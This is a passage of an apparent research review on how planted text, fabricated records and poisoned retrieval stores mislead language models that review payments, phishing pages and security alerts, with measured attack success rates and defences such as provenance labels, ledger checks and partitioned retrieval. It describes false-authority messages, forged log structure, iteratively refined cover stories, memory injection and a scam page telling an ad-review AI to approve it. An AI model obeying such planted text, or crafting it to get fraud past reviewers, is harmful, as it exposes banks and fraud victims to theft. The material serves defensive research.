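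The defence raised Gemma's false-alarm rate on 250 legitimate but little-visited websites from 6.5% to 25.2%. Some of Gemma's apparent resistance to attack may come from the same shift, because a model that answers "phishing" more often will also do so on altered pages. Fraud is rare in card payments, so a reviewer that wrongly flagged a quarter of honest customers would be useless, however well it resisted manipulation. GPT-5 did not have this problem. The extra processing added about three seconds to a check of nearly fifteen.

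Models given narrower tasks were still vulnerable to injected text. In a further test, Koide and colleagues took two components from existing phishing detectors, one that only decides whether a page asks for login details and one that only names the brand. Text planted in 40 pages corrupted 2.5% to 25% of the first component's answers and 2.5% to 12.5% of the second's, depending on the model. Monzo uses a language model to rate a customer's story and a statistical model to estimate the risk, which limits the damage from a bad answer, but these results suggest that it would not prevent one.

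The researchers looked for real phishing pages that already used such text against language models and found no clear example. *Fooling AI Agents*, published in March 2026 by Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, has since described a related case in advertising. A scam page for "military glasses" contained hidden text for an AI system that reviews advertisements. The text falsely claimed that a compliance team had already validated the advertisement and told the system to approve it. Unit 42 knew of no confirmed success against a working review system, but the page is good evidence that a fraudster thought the attempt worthwhile.

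### Planted text in security logs

Security logs look more like payment records than web pages do. Each entry is a short list of named fields, and outsiders write some of them, such as the username in a failed login or the address in a web request. The attacker also needs no separate step to deliver the planted text, because a suspicious request automatically creates the log entry that contains it.

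In *Poisoning the Watchtower*, Pandey and Bhujang (2026) gave such logs to gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, and asked it to classify each entry, summarise it or recommend a response. They generated 200 log entries for each task, 120 of them malicious, and planted text in one field of each malicious entry. They tested four kinds of planted text against four levels of protection on all three tasks, making 48 combinations.

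One kind of text plainly told the model to disregard its instructions. Another claimed the authority of a security administrator. A third imitated the markers that end a log entry and introduce a conclusion, a method closely related to fabricating records. The fourth disguised a command as encoded data and failed in every combination. The table gives the success rates for the other three.

| Task and planted text | No defence | Fields marked as data | Marked, with suspicious words removed | Marked, with fixed forms of answer |
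|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification: override command | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Classification: false authority | 68% | 15% | 22% | 33% |
| Classification: forged structure | 17% | 17% | 22% | 16% |
| Summary: override command | 7% | 5% | 15% | 0% |
| Summary: false authority | 49% | 44% | 35% | 24% |
| Summary: forged structure | 96% | 75% | 27% | 38% |
| Recommendation: override command | 9% | 4% | 8% | 1% |
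| Recommendation: false authority | 34% | 11% | 21% | 20% |
| Recommendation: forged structure | 39% | 37% | 8% | 10% |

Override commands alone never changed a classification on this task, probably because developers have trained models against that familiar wording. Messages that falsely claimed authority made an undefended model label 68% of the malicious entries harmless. These messages typically also gave an order, so we cannot tell from the experiment how much the claim and the order each contributed.

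Marking the fields as data cut the false-authority rate to 15%. The rate was higher, at 33%, when a fixed set of permitted answers was added. Limiting the choice of labels can prevent strange output, but the model has already read the false claim by the time it chooses one. Differences of less than about nine percentage points in this table could easily be due to chance.

Errors in the summaries would be harder to notice. Without defences, forged structure corrupted 96% of the summaries, but none of those gave an explicit verdict of harmless. Instead, they left out the attack, described it mildly or implied that nobody needed to act. A monitor that searched for the word "benign" would have missed almost all of them. This is a serious weakness for designs such as the FAA framework, in which one agent writes a report on a transaction and another reaches a verdict from the report alone. A human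 reader might miss the errors too. Breitinger and colleagues cite automation bias, people's tendency to check an automated result less carefully than their own work, as their reason for counting a misleading conclusion as a successful attack unless the model specifically warns about the error.

Pandey and Bhujang also built a simulated analyst, a simple program with responses set to match earlier research on injection. It predicted that override commands would fool an undefended classifier 92% of the time, but the true figure was zero. Across all the combinations for each task, the correlation between predicted and measured success was only 0.22 for classification, 0.42 for summaries and 0.47 for recommendations, where 1 would be a perfect match. Attack research goes out of date quickly, so a bank that relied on old results would prepare for the wrong attack.

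That warning applies to the experiment itself, which tested one small model, now more than two years old, on artificial logs with a single attempt per entry. Larger models have improved since, and attackers can revise a message that fails.

### A newer model and an attacker who tries again

*Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, November 2026) addressed both of those gaps. Canale simulated a large company's computer network and used Google's Gemini 4, one of the leading models at the time, to review security alerts. The model could close an alert or leave it for an analyst, and the prompt included an instruction to treat every field as untrusted data. Canale ran the same tests on Gemini 3.1 flash-lite, an older and cheaper model.

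Fixed messages written as commands hardly worked, causing flash-lite to close one extra case and Gemini 4 none. Canale then used another language model as the attacker. It wrote text for fields that a real intruder could fill in, saw only whether the alert had closed, and tried again if it had not. The messages that worked were cover stories that gave suspicious activity an everyday business reason. Canale writes that telling a model to treat fields as data "does not stop content that is data".

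Flash-lite closed 22% of the attacked alerts after one attempt and 56% within eight. Gemini 4 closed 17% after one attempt, and three more attempts closed no others. These percentages exclude alerts that the models had wrongly closed before anyone planted text (19 of 46 for flash-lite and 4 of 28 for Gemini 4). The Gemini 4 figure is based on four alerts out of 24, so the true rate could plausibly be from about 7% to 36%. Still, it is the best available indication that a current model can still be misled by false claims after it has stopped following blunt commands.

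Limiting the model's authority made attacks succeed less often. Canale added a rule that let the model close an alert only if its stated confidence was at least 90% and other software had rated the risk below a fixed level. The success rate within the permitted attempts fell from 56% to 30% for flash-lite and from 17% to 8% for Gemini 4. In a fuller version of the system, high-risk alerts went straight to analysts, bypassing the model. The attacker targeted seven intrusions in that version and got Gemini 4 to close two alerts, but all seven intrusions remained visible to analysts because each had triggered another alert based on records the attacker could not write.

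Seven is a small number, and the simulated network was unusually well instrumented, but the reason for the result would also apply to payments. A fraudulent transfer can leave traces in the login history, the device used and the age of the payee's account, and a lie in the reference text changes none of them. OpenAI recommends a similar approach. It compares an AI agent to a support employee whom customers will sometimes deceive, so the employer caps the refunds the employee can grant.

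### How much carries over to payments

Payment text is shorter than a web page, which leaves less room for an elaborate deception. In the closest test, Koide and colleagues left the phishing page unchanged and put the planted text only in its web address. Under the simple prompt, the attack's success rate fell to 20.0% for GPT-5, 33.5% for Grok 4 Fast and 22.0% for Llama 4. Gemma had failed on most of the altered pages but did not fail once in this test. With InjectDefuser, the rate was 8% or lower for every model. A bank's 140 characters of free text allow spaces and full sentences, which makes them easier to write in than a web address, so the length limit probably reduces the risk without coming close to removing it. The planted text in the log experiment also had to fit in short fields.

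A fraudster can make an attempt with a transfer as small as the €0.02 one at bunq, but risks exposure, which matters more than the money. To learn whether a particular note gets a suspicious payment approved, the fraudster has to attach it to a payment that would otherwise be stopped. Testing the note on a small, innocent-looking transfer reveals almost nothing, because the bank would have approved that transfer anyway. If the test fails, the bank may freeze the account, and the fraudster then has to find another before trying again, whereas someone who runs a phishing site can replace a page in minutes.

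Payments also come from identified accounts. Phishing pages and attempted logins can be anonymous, but a bank knows which customer sent a transfer and can examine that customer's other notes once it spots one suspicious message. This discourages repeated attempts more than a single large theft. Identifying the sender also works poorly when the sender is innocent. A fraudster may have taken over the account, or may have talked its owner into making the payment, which is how most fraudulent credit transfers in Europe happen. Knowing the victim's identity then does little to help the bank find out who wrote the message.

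Attacks are also harder when the attacker has a limited view of the verdict. Canale's attacker learned after every attempt whether the alert had closed, while a fraudster usually learns only whether the money arrived. If it did not, the cause might have been the language model, a fixed rule, an analyst or the receiving bank. If the model reviews payments after they have gone through, the fraudster may learn nothing for days. Flash-lite's rise from 22% to 56% shows how much feedback can help against a weaker model, so hiding the reason for a refusal has some value.

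That protection is weaker if the attacker can practise elsewhere. Breitinger and colleagues note that a commercial forensic product gives every customer the same prompts and procedures, so a suspect who guesses which product the police use can study a copy in advance. Fraud-detection software may have the same weakness if many banks buy it from one vendor. Practising on a copy is imperfect because the bank may run a different version or combine the model with its own rules, but the attacker loses no accounts and attracts no attention.

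The success rates measured on phishing pages and security logs cannot be used to estimate the rate for a model that reviews payments. The systems differ too much, and even within one experiment the rate ranged from almost zero to more than half depending on the model. The ranking of attacks should transfer more reliably. A bank has more reason to worry about a believable explanation than about a note that tells the model to ignore its instructions, and a filter that catches only such notes will look more effective in tests than it is.

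Banks have an advantage over phishing detectors in dealing with lies, because many useful claims about a payment concern the bank's own actions or the account's history, which software can check in the system of record. Claims about the outside world are harder to check, since no ledger can show whether the payee is really the customer's cousin or whether the money is for a new roof.

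## Genuine records created to mislead later retrieval

An attacker can plant a misleading record by making a real payment. Suppose the attacker controls several bank accounts and sends ordinary-looking payments between them. Weeks later, the attacker moves stolen money in a payment of similar size and kind. The search for similar past payments returns the earlier ones, each labelled legitimate, and the model classifies the new payment as harmless.

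Checking records against the ledger exposes fabricated transactions, but not real payments made to plant misleading records, because the money really moved and every field may be accurate. The deception lies in the customer's reason for making the payment, which no database stores.

The two-cent transfer at bunq was a planted record that worked through the words in its description. A planted record can also mislead without such words, through its amount, its timing and the label the bank gave it.

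### Being retrieved and changing the answer

The idea comes from attacks on systems that answer questions from a collection of documents. In *PoisonedRAG*, Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024) explain that such an attack succeeds only if the search retrieves the planted text for the target question and the text then leads the model to the attacker's answer. They wrote each text in two parts, one resembling the question so that the search would retrieve it and the other stating the false answer. With five such texts per target question in a collection of 2.68 million, the system gave the attacker's answer to 97% of the target questions.

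That attack needed new texts for every question. In *UniC-RAG*, Geng, Wang and colleagues (2025) created 100 texts that worked on 500 to 2,000 varied questions at once. They measured the two conditions separately, and both rates exceeded 90%. They assumed the attacker had a copy of the search model, which is realistic when a system uses a public one.

In payments, the customer can affect the first condition but doesn't write the part of the record that influences the model's output. In a system like FinFRE-RAG, that part is the label, which the bank supplies.

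FinFRE-RAG's similarity measure also makes the first condition easier to meet, because it doesn't account for how far a payment is from the average overall. A bank could reduce this risk by also requiring similar amounts.

### How an undisputed fraud becomes a precedent

A bank can confirm fraud, but for most other payments it knows only that nobody has complained. If the retrieval store labels every undisputed payment legitimate, a successful fraud will serve as an example of a legitimate payment until someone reports it. A similar fraud may get through in the meantime and be stored as another legitimate example.

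The closest evidence from banking concerns statistical models that banks regularly retrain on recent payments. Paladini, Monti and colleagues (2023), in *Fraud Detection Under Siege*, simulated a fraudster who had taken over customers' accounts. The fraudster studied each victim's spending, invented transfers that resembled it, and tested them on a copy of the bank's detector that the fraudster had built. Transfers that the real detector then accepted entered its training data as legitimate, and after the next retraining the fraudster tried larger amounts.

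The researchers used about a million real transfers from an Italian bank and added synthetic frauds. A fraudster who knew everything about the detector went unnoticed and stole up to €1 million from 30 victims. When the fraudster had partial or no knowledge of the detector, it caught 55% to 91% of the attacks. Those attacks still lasted up to a couple of months, and the average theft ranged from about €42,000 to €388,000 depending on the setting.

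The simulation probably overstates these losses, because it protected a victim only after the detector had flagged a transfer, while real victims also read their statements and complain. Still, the experiment shows how attackers can benefit from wrong labels without access to the labelling system. Retrieval could make the cycle faster, because it needs no retraining.

Paladini and colleagues defended the models by altering some legitimate transfers to look like the expected frauds, labelling them fraudulent and adding them to the training data. Against attackers with limited knowledge, this defence sometimes stopped every fraud and otherwise cut the average loss by 32% to 96%. It also increased false alarms by 13% to 83%, depending on the model.

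*Adversarial Learning in Real-World Fraud Detection* (2023) argues that even many fraudsters working together would struggle to add enough transactions to affect the training of a bank's model, because banks process so many. Experiments that corrupt labels do tend to change many of them. *When AI Meets Wall Street* (2026), a survey of AI in finance, cites an experiment on insurance claims in which reversing 5% of the labels cut the share of frauds detected from 88% to 47%. In a store of 500,000 payments, 5% would be 25,000 records.

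The objection is much weaker for retrieval, because the attacker only has to influence the part of the store that resembles one future payment. Ten planted records are 0.002% of that store, but they could be half of the 20 examples the model receives.

### How many of twenty neighbours can mislead

A simple calculation shows how much a bank can tolerate. It is an illustration with invented rules, and real language models do not count votes so strictly, although FinFRE-RAG's models often followed the majority label. Suppose the system retrieves 20 neighbours and calls a payment fraudulent if at least 11 of them are labelled as fraud. Without an attack, $f$ of the 20 would be frauds. The attacker then plants $k$ records labelled legitimate, and in the worst case each one pushes a fraud out of the top 20. The verdict stays correct as long as

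$$f - k \geq 11, \quad \text{or} \quad k \leq f - 11.$$

The bank could also cap each customer at one or two of the 20 neighbours. This would force the attacker to spread the planted records over more accounts, though it would not change how many are needed to alter the verdict.

| Frauds among the 20 before the attack | Planted records tolerated | Planted records that change the verdict | Accounts needed, cap of two | Accounts needed, cap of one |
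|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 9 | 10 | 5 | 10 |
| 17 | 6 | 7 | 4 | 7 |
| 14 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| 12 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |

Without a cap, an attacker needs only one account to overturn the result in every row. A cap raises the number of accounts needed to overturn a clear case, but a borderline case still takes few. A bank could therefore send cases with a narrow majority to an analyst, whatever the model concludes.

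With a waiting period, the bank excludes undisputed payments from the store until they reach a certain age. Suppose the attacker's ten planted records are real frauds that nobody has reported yet. If each has a 10% chance of remaining undiscovered for that long, on average one of the ten will enter the store as legitimate. The chance that four or more enter is about 1.3% if the discoveries are independent. But if all ten come from one victim's account, there is a 10% chance that the victim doesn't check it in time and all ten enter.

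On the card system that Nguyen and colleagues measured, most discoveries of fraud came within about ten days, so waiting a few weeks would remove many wrong labels. Waiting would not remove payments between the attacker's own accounts, because they have no victim to complain and the label "legitimate" may even be correct. The cap is more useful against these payments, provided the bank can tell when one person controls several accounts.

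The wait should apply only to payments presumed legitimate, because a bank wants confirmed frauds in the store immediately. But this creates a bias against new shops. At first, the only eligible records of payments to a new shop will be frauds, so its honest customers may face more false alarms. Another option is to retrieve recent payments but describe them to the model as "not yet settled". This would keep the information without presenting it as evidence of legitimacy, though a bank would have to test whether its model actually treats these payments differently from settled ones.

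### Evidence from forecasting and agent memory

None of the language-model experiments below involved payments. In the most informative recent one, *One Fabrication Is Enough*, Zhang and Stadie (2026) attacked forecasting systems that search the news before predicting share prices, political events, sports results or economic figures. Their attacker knows the question but never sees the system, and publishes one invented news report that contains no instructions to the model. They tested 183 questions about stocks and 308 from prediction markets, using archives of roughly 2,900 to 4,500 passages of real news from 2026.

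To measure the effect of the report alone, Zhang and Stadie placed it first among the five passages the model received. Among forecasts that had opposed the attacker's side, 82% of those for stocks and 74% of those for prediction markets switched to it. Some of this was chance, since repeating a stock forecast without the report reversed it 17% of the time. But a genuine article in the same position changed only 22% of stock decisions, compared with 64% for the invented one, so most of the effect came from the false claim.

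Getting the report retrieved was harder. Systems that gathered evidence only once retrieved it in 2% to 15% of runs, depending on the search method. Zhang and Stadie also rebuilt two leading forecasting systems, in which eight or ten agents each run several searches, and these retrieved the report in 88% and 90% of runs. The archives were far smaller than the web, so the rates on the web may be lower. Still, the gap suggests that systems like the FAA framework, which query a database repeatedly during an investigation, are at greater risk, because each query is another chance to retrieve a planted record.

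The models could not reliably tell the false reports from genuine passages. When asked about each passage separately, they called 98% of the false reports fabricated, but also 46% of the genuine passages. The events were too recent for the models to have learned about them in training. In one of the rebuilt systems, a supervising agent remarked in 29% of attacked runs that the story rested on a single report or was missing from other coverage. The supervising agent could replace the other agents' forecast only when highly confident, which happened in 10 of 300 runs. A fraud system could make better use of such doubts by sending the case to an analyst.

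*The Corroboration Illusion* (Lu and Zhang, 2026) studied the same kind of attacker with smaller open models. According to Zhang and Stadie, a single article reversed about half of the forecasts in that study, and adding more articles increased the effect.

A fraud detector shares the weakness behind these results, since the model has no more prior information about a stranger's payments than about last week's news. But the percentages can't be assumed to apply to fraud detection. The false report was one passage in five and described a striking event that bore directly on the question, whereas a planted payment might be one record in 20 and contains no claim. Those differences make the bank safer. However, a reader can check a news story against a second source, while a planted payment really took place and needs no corroboration.

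The harm would also show up differently in fraud detection. The attacked stock forecasts were right 52% of the time, up from 48% before the attack, because the attacker had picked the correct direction about half the time. When the attacker picked the wrong direction, accuracy fell from 50% to 15%. A fraudster always wants the wrong verdict, so planted records would reduce a detector's accuracy, but only on a few payments whose true labels arrive late.

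Another comparable attack targets AI agents that save their past tasks and retrieve similar ones as examples. Dong, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction*, showed that an ordinary user could corrupt this memory just by asking questions. The user's requests led the agent to write misleading reasoning, which it saved and later applied to another person's request. In tests on shopping, medical-records and question-answering agents, 98.2% of attempts to save such records succeeded, and the agent followed the misleading reasoning in 76.8% of attacks. The agents used GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which are now old models.

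The attack depends on users sharing one memory and on their feedback determining what the agent saves. A fraud-investigation assistant may well share its memory across cases so that it can learn from earlier ones. But suspects don't normally talk to the assistant or approve its work. They would have to influence it through the text in their payments and documents, and an analyst could reject the assistant's conclusion. The danger is greatest if the assistant automatically saves the cases it closes, because one wrongly closed case could then contribute to another.

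### Changing the search and filtering its results

Many retrieval systems use vector search, in which a model turns each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. An attacker with a copy of the model can adjust a text by computation until it lies close to the target question. Keyword search instead ranks texts by the exact words they share with the question. Thornton (2026), in *Semantic Chameleon*, combined the two:

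$$\text{score} = \alpha v + (1 - \alpha) b$$

Here $v$ is the vector score and $b$ the keyword score, both rescaled from 0 to 1, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between them. Each attack used a pair of documents and could work only if the system retrieved both together. In a collection of 67,941 posts from a security forum, vector search retrieved both documents in 19 of 50 attacks. The combined search did so in none of them, even when keywords had a weight of only 30%.

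Thornton then optimised the documents for both kinds of search, and the combined search retrieved the pair in all 25 attempts. He still considers the defence a significant obstacle, because only 20% to 44% of these attacks also kept the documents out of the results for harmless questions. But the original attack on vector search had met that stricter standard only 6% of the time. The later test used a sample of 2,000 documents, which makes retrieval easier, so the figures are not fully comparable. Combined search stops an attacker who has not prepared for it, but it is unclear from these tests whether it slows down an attacker who optimises for both kinds of search.

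In Zhang and Stadie's experiment, combined search found the invented report in 15% of runs, while the other four methods found it in 2% to 4%. Keyword matching favours articles about exactly the right company and event, as the false report was. A planted payment is likewise an ordinary record that is relevant to the search, so combined search is a poor defence against it. FinFRE-RAG also has no keywords to match, because it compares numerical features.

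Filters examine the documents after the search. *TRIS* (Bin Munir, Ononto and colleagues, 2026) uses up to three. One re-embeds the documents with a second model, groups them and keeps the largest group. Another discards documents whose opening words largely repeat the question. If their results differ, a language model answers the question from memory and removes documents that clearly contradict its answer.

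On three sets of 100 questions, the filters cut attack success from 67%, 87% and 64% to 3%, 14% and 4%. With TrustRAG, an earlier filter, the rates were 2%, 11% and 20%. When the researchers reworded the planted texts to avoid repeating the question, success on the first set was 32%. Running the language-model check every time cut that to 15%, but added 16 to 19 seconds per question.

Little of this protection would carry over to payments. A planted payment resembles honest ones, so grouping is unlikely to separate it, and it contains no copied question. The language model also has no information about whether a particular transfer was honest, so the *TRIS* check, which keeps any document it cannot judge, would probably keep nearly every payment. A stricter filter would remove too many honest payments. When Zhang and Stadie had the forecasting model remove any passage it considered fabricated,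 reversals fell from 74% to 23%, but the model also discarded 34% of the genuine passages.

### Limiting what a few records can do

Aggregation accepts that some planted records will get through and combines the evidence so that a minority cannot control the answer. Tan, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *PRA-RAG*, offer a method with a mathematical guarantee. In its standard setting it works as follows:

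1. The system retrieves eight texts, somewhat more than it needs.
2. It forms every possible group of three, which makes 56 groups.
3. It computes an embedding for each text and joins the three in each group into one long vector.
4. For each group, it measures the angles to all the others and finds the smallest radius that takes in more than half of the 56 groups. It selects the group with the smallest radius, which lies where the groups are most tightly packed.
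5. It averages the embeddings of the three selected texts, giving more weight to those closest to the question. The model answers from this average, which software first turns back into words if the model accepts only text.

The method relies on groups without any planted text being in the majority. If the system retrieves $K$ texts, of which $\varepsilon$ are planted, and forms groups of $n$, the condition is

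$$\binom{K-\varepsilon}{n} > \frac{1}{2}\binom{K}{n}.$$

The left side counts the clean groups. With eight texts and one planted, 35 of the 56 groups are clean and the condition holds. With two planted, only 20 are clean and the condition fails. With 20 texts in groups of three, the method tolerates three planted texts, which leave 680 of 1,140 groups clean. A fourth would leave only 560. A simple vote among 20 unanimous neighbours tolerates nine. Grouping lowers the limit because each planted text contaminates every group that contains it.

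The proof limits the angle by which planted texts can move the selected result. For Mistral-7B, one of the tested models, the average limit was between about 70 and 90 degrees. Vectors 90 degrees apart have a similarity of zero, so a limit this loose gives little assurance that the answer will stay the same. To conclude that the selected group is clean, the researchers must also assume that clean groups lie close together and contaminated ones lie measurably farther away. They acknowledge that without such a gap, no method based on geometry can guarantee a clean choice.

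The method did much better in tests than its guarantee. With the Vicuna-7B model on one set of questions, it cut attack success from 33% to 1%, compared with 6% for TrustRAG and 7% for RobustRAG, an older aggregation method. The researchers describe this test as 20% poisoning, but they rounded down to one planted text in eight. In another test they planted four texts among 20, one more than the condition allows for groups of three, and attack success was still no more than 2%, probably because the planted texts had visibly different embeddings from the clean ones. The method may therefore fail in the case that matters to a bank, where a payment is made to resemble honest ones and would not stand out in this way.

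Question-answering defences also treat disagreement between documents as a warning, which makes sense when every document addresses the same question. *ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) has the model answer from each document separately, tests every pair of answers for contradictions and keeps a consistent set, favouring documents that the search ranked highly. But past payments are separate cases, and two almost identical transfers can have different labels because one customer was defrauded and the other was not. Discarding the minority could therefore remove the only warning of fraud.

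Partitioned retrieval looks more promising for a bank. Zhang and Stadie divided the archive into eight parts, ran a separate search and forecast on each, and reported the median. One false article could reach only one run, and reversals fell from 82% to 14%, about the rate expected by chance. With no attack, the defence changed 21% of decisions, while repeating the undefended forecasts changed 9%. Four differently written versions of the article raised reversals to 38% because they reached several parts.

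Adding the passage filter inside each part reduced that figure to 11%. Sixteen altered copies of a genuine article still produced 18%, twice the rate expected by chance. Partitioning and filtering together needed 48 model calls per forecast and discarded 39% of the genuine passages. Forecasters that search the open web cannot partition it, but a bank can partition its retrieval store because it owns the store.

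A bank could also improve on the experiment by assigning records to parts by customer, so that each customer's payments stay together. An attacker would then need accounts in at least four parts to move the median of eight verdicts beyond the range of the untouched ones. But fraud is rare. If the store holds 40 frauds that resemble a payment, each part will contain about five, and a run that retrieves 20 neighbours will find mostly legitimate payments even without an attack. The bank would have to retrieve fewer neighbours in each run, which would make each verdict less reliable, or keep confirmed frauds in every part and divide only the payments it presumes to be legitimate.

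## Checking where each record and field came from

Unlike a planted record, a fabricated one has no entry in the bank's ledger, so software can catch it without judging how convincing the text is. The argument for working this way is short:

1. A language model cannot reliably tell genuine records from imitations by reading them.
2. The bank holds the genuine records in a place where the suspect cannot write.
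3. Ordinary code, not the model, should therefore establish which records exist, how many there are, who sent them and what status they have.

### What a model can learn by reading

*Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested how often models mistake imitations for real records. The researchers gave six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google structured data, such as emails, calendar entries and comments on software projects, and asked simple questions, such as who wrote the first comment. The data was in JSON, a common format that uses punctuation to show where each field begins and ends. When the researchers planted an imitation in a field that outsiders can write, the models based their answers on it in 31% to 43% of attempts. The models sometimes accepted punctuation that only resembled the real markers, a mistake that a conventional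 program would not have made because it applies exact rules about where a field ends.

All six models date from the second half of 2025, and current ones may do better. In a format like JSON, software adds escape characters to punctuation inside a field, and a careful enough model could use them to recognize an imitation record. In a plain list of payments, however, an imitation can match the genuine entries exactly, in which case no model can tell them apart from the text alone.

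The software could instead tell the model where each passage came from. Two experiments suggest that this helps less than one would hope. In *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection*, Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave four open models 450 tasks with a clear right next action. They then added a statement that pointed to a different action and labeled the statement as either a trusted current record or an untrusted external note. The untrusted version still reduced the models' support for the right action about half as much as the trusted version.

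In a further test, the researchers removed one piece of trusted evidence at a time. In 2.4% of comparisons, a model that had been right went wrong after the removal, then was right again when the untrusted material was also removed. That share is small, but a fraud reviewer may often have a reassuring note and no record to check it against.

Louck, Dvir and Stulman (2026), in *Standing, Not Truth*, had models choose between two software packages when one package's publisher had falsely written that the other was no longer maintained. With Gemini 3.1 flash-lite, the false claim succeeded in all 72 tests. It still succeeded in all 72 when software presented each description as a quotation from its publisher, because the model repeated the attribution in its answer but treated the claim as established. A warning that nobody had verified the descriptions reduced the successes to 51. Across 13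 other models, the claim succeeded in anywhere from none to almost all of the tests, so a bank would have to test the model it uses.

### What the ledger can settle

For payments through the bank's own accounts, the system of record holds the amount, the date, the accounts and whether the payment was completed or returned. Code can look these up exactly, and no wording in the reference text will change the result. This check is weaker where the bank has no record of its own. For example, a customer may upload a screenshot of a payment made through another bank, or a support transcript may describe a telephone call that nobody logged. In those cases, code can establish only that the bank has no confirmation.

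Even a ledger entry can be misread. The sender's account number identifies the account but not who used it that day. The label "legitimate" may only mean that no one has disputed the transaction yet, so a bank might store "undisputed after 12 days" instead.

Comparing a written claim with a stored value can also produce errors. Louck and colleagues checked claims about release dates against the dates held by the package registry. When a claim gave an earliest or latest date, their check caught all 40 false claims and raised one false alarm in 40. When a claim gave a single approximate date, the check caught only 25 of 40 and raised 21 false alarms, because it treated the name of a month as a particular day. A bank can avoid most of these errors by making the model refer to payments by identifier instead of describing them in words.

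Giving the model the correct facts is also not enough. In another experiment, Louck and colleagues told the model to choose the package with the more recent date in a named field. The model still followed the false claim in 45 of 72 tests. In one of them, it quoted both dates correctly and then chose the older package because its description called it the successor. Code therefore has to supply the facts before the model answers and then make sure the answer agrees with them.

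### Five checks before a verdict counts

*Agentic AI Defense* (2026) distinguishes two families of defence. Content scanning searches text for signs of an attack, while provenance tracking labels text by its source and restricts what untrusted text can cause. A fraud system could apply the second approach in this order:

1. **Label every field by who could write it.** Three labels may be enough: written by the bank, written by a customer and checked by the bank, and written by a customer and unchecked. Reference text gets the last of these. Anything derived from a field keeps its label, so a model's summary of a payment note is as untrusted as the note.
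2. **Keep untrusted text apart from trusted fields.** Code builds the list of past payments from the ledger, with no free text in it. Merchant names can become neutral codes, which would have prevented the false alarms that the word "fraud" caused in the FAA framework.
3. **Require the verdict to cite record identifiers.** Each statement about a past payment has to name the payment it relies on. If software invents new identifiers for every case, a sender cannot know them in advance.
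4. **Confirm each identifier, amount and status in the system of record.** Code also does the counting and adding up.
5. **Reject any conclusion that rests only on untrusted text.** The case then goes to an analyst.

If $C$ is the set of records the model cites and $R$ the set the search returned, the fourth check comes to

$$C \subseteq R \quad \text{and} \quad m(c) = \ell(c) \text{ for every } c \text{ in } C,$$

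where $m(c)$ is what the verdict gives as the amount, sender and status of record $c$, and $\ell(c)$ is what the ledger holds.

Suppose a customer sends €4,900 to a payee, and the search returns three earlier payments. The reference text of one is written to look like the record of a fourth, much larger payment. The model recommends closing the case because the payee appears to have received a similar sum before.

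| Record cited | Returned by the search | Amount in the verdict | Amount in the ledger | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K7 | Yes | €40 | €40 | Confirmed |
| Q2 | Yes | €55 | €55 | Confirmed |
| M9 | Yes | €60 | €60 | Confirmed |
| T4 | No | €4,750 | No entry | Rejected |

Without T4, the new payment is about 80 times larger than anything the payee has received from this customer, and the reason for closing the case no longer holds. If the imitation had carried the identifier K7, the amounts would not have matched, and if the verdict had only mentioned "four earlier payments", the count would have been wrong.

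A fabricated record can still influence a verdict that never cites it. For example, the model might close the case and list only K7, Q2 and M9 as reasons. If the free text goes into a separate call, as the second check requires, the model that compares payments never receives the fabricated record. A bank that cannot use separate calls could rerun the model without the free text and see whether the verdict changes, although some verdicts will change by chance.

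Louck and colleagues found that AttriGuard, a published defence built on a similar idea, stopped only 7 of 131 attacks on their task and altered 24 of 348 choices where there was no attack. A product description is supposed to influence a purchase, so its influence was not evidence of manipulation. A bank is better placed because it can decide in advance that reference text may never be a reason to clear a payment.

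None of these checks stops a planted record, which has a real identifier and a correct amount.

### How well such defences worked

Choi and colleagues tested two lightweight defences on their JSON data. In the first, software added six random characters to the end of every field name and told the model to trust only fields with that ending. The attack success rate fell from 31–43% to 3.0% or less for all six models, and stayed that low even when the attacker had the right characters. Accuracy on ordinary questions hardly changed for four of the models, but it fell from 81% to 74% for Claude Opus 4.5 and from 84% to 79% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

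The second defence stripped structural characters such as quotation marks and brackets from the untrusted fields. It worked about as well against the attack as the first, but accuracy on ordinary questions fell from 81–85% to 68–72% because it also damaged web addresses and file paths that the model needed. Payment notes contain fewer of these, so a bank might lose less accuracy. The minimum character set for euro transfers already excludes some of the same punctuation, but this gives limited protection when models accept imperfect imitations.

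The results were less encouraging when GPT-5.2 worked as an agent, using software tools to complete 96 simulated tasks in office work, chat, travel and banking. Choi and colleagues attacked it with 108 fabricated records and 935 planted instructions. Without any added defence, only 0.2% of the planted instructions succeeded.

| Defence | Fabricated records that succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed |
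|---|---|---|
| None added | 49.1% | 86.5% |
| Random field names | 28.7% | 83.3% |
| Written rules on permitted actions (Progent) | 22.2% | 81.4% |
| Strict tracking of data flow (CaMeL) | 0% | 36.5% |

When field names had random endings, the attacks that still worked mostly added an item to a list that the agent processed as a whole. In one example, the agent had to total an account's transactions and included a fake one, even though its field names lacked the random ending. This is the result most relevant to fraud review, which depends on the number and size of an account's payments. It supports having code do the counting. However, only nine of the 108 attacks were in banking, and none targeted a fraud detector.

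Screening the input helped little. A filter trained to recognise injected instructions detected about a third of the planted instructions and none of the fabricated records. Another tool, which checked whether the agent's actions matched the user's request, referred 14 of the 108 attacks to an analyst. It gave the right reason for only one, so the other 13 referrals would have led the analyst to look in the wrong place.

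In CaMeL, one model plans the work without seeing untrusted data, a second extracts values from that data, and software uses labels to track where each value goes. Strict mode also tracks indirect influence, as when an untrusted value determines which step comes next, and it stopped every attack. In normal mode, 23.1% of the attacks succeeded. Choi and colleagues traced this to a programming error that dropped the labels when the second model extracted a value.

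Tracking is difficult because language models rarely copy text unchanged. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) explains that they paraphrase, summarise and translate, so there is no obvious way to carry a label from the original words to the new ones. Untrusted text can also influence a decision without any of its words appearing in the result. *AGATE* (2026), which describes another provenance-based defence, identifies rewritten values and legitimate reuse of content as hard cases. The safe solution is to treat everything a model writes after reading untrusted text as untrusted. In the FAA framework, that would include the whole report the last agent uses to reach its verdict.

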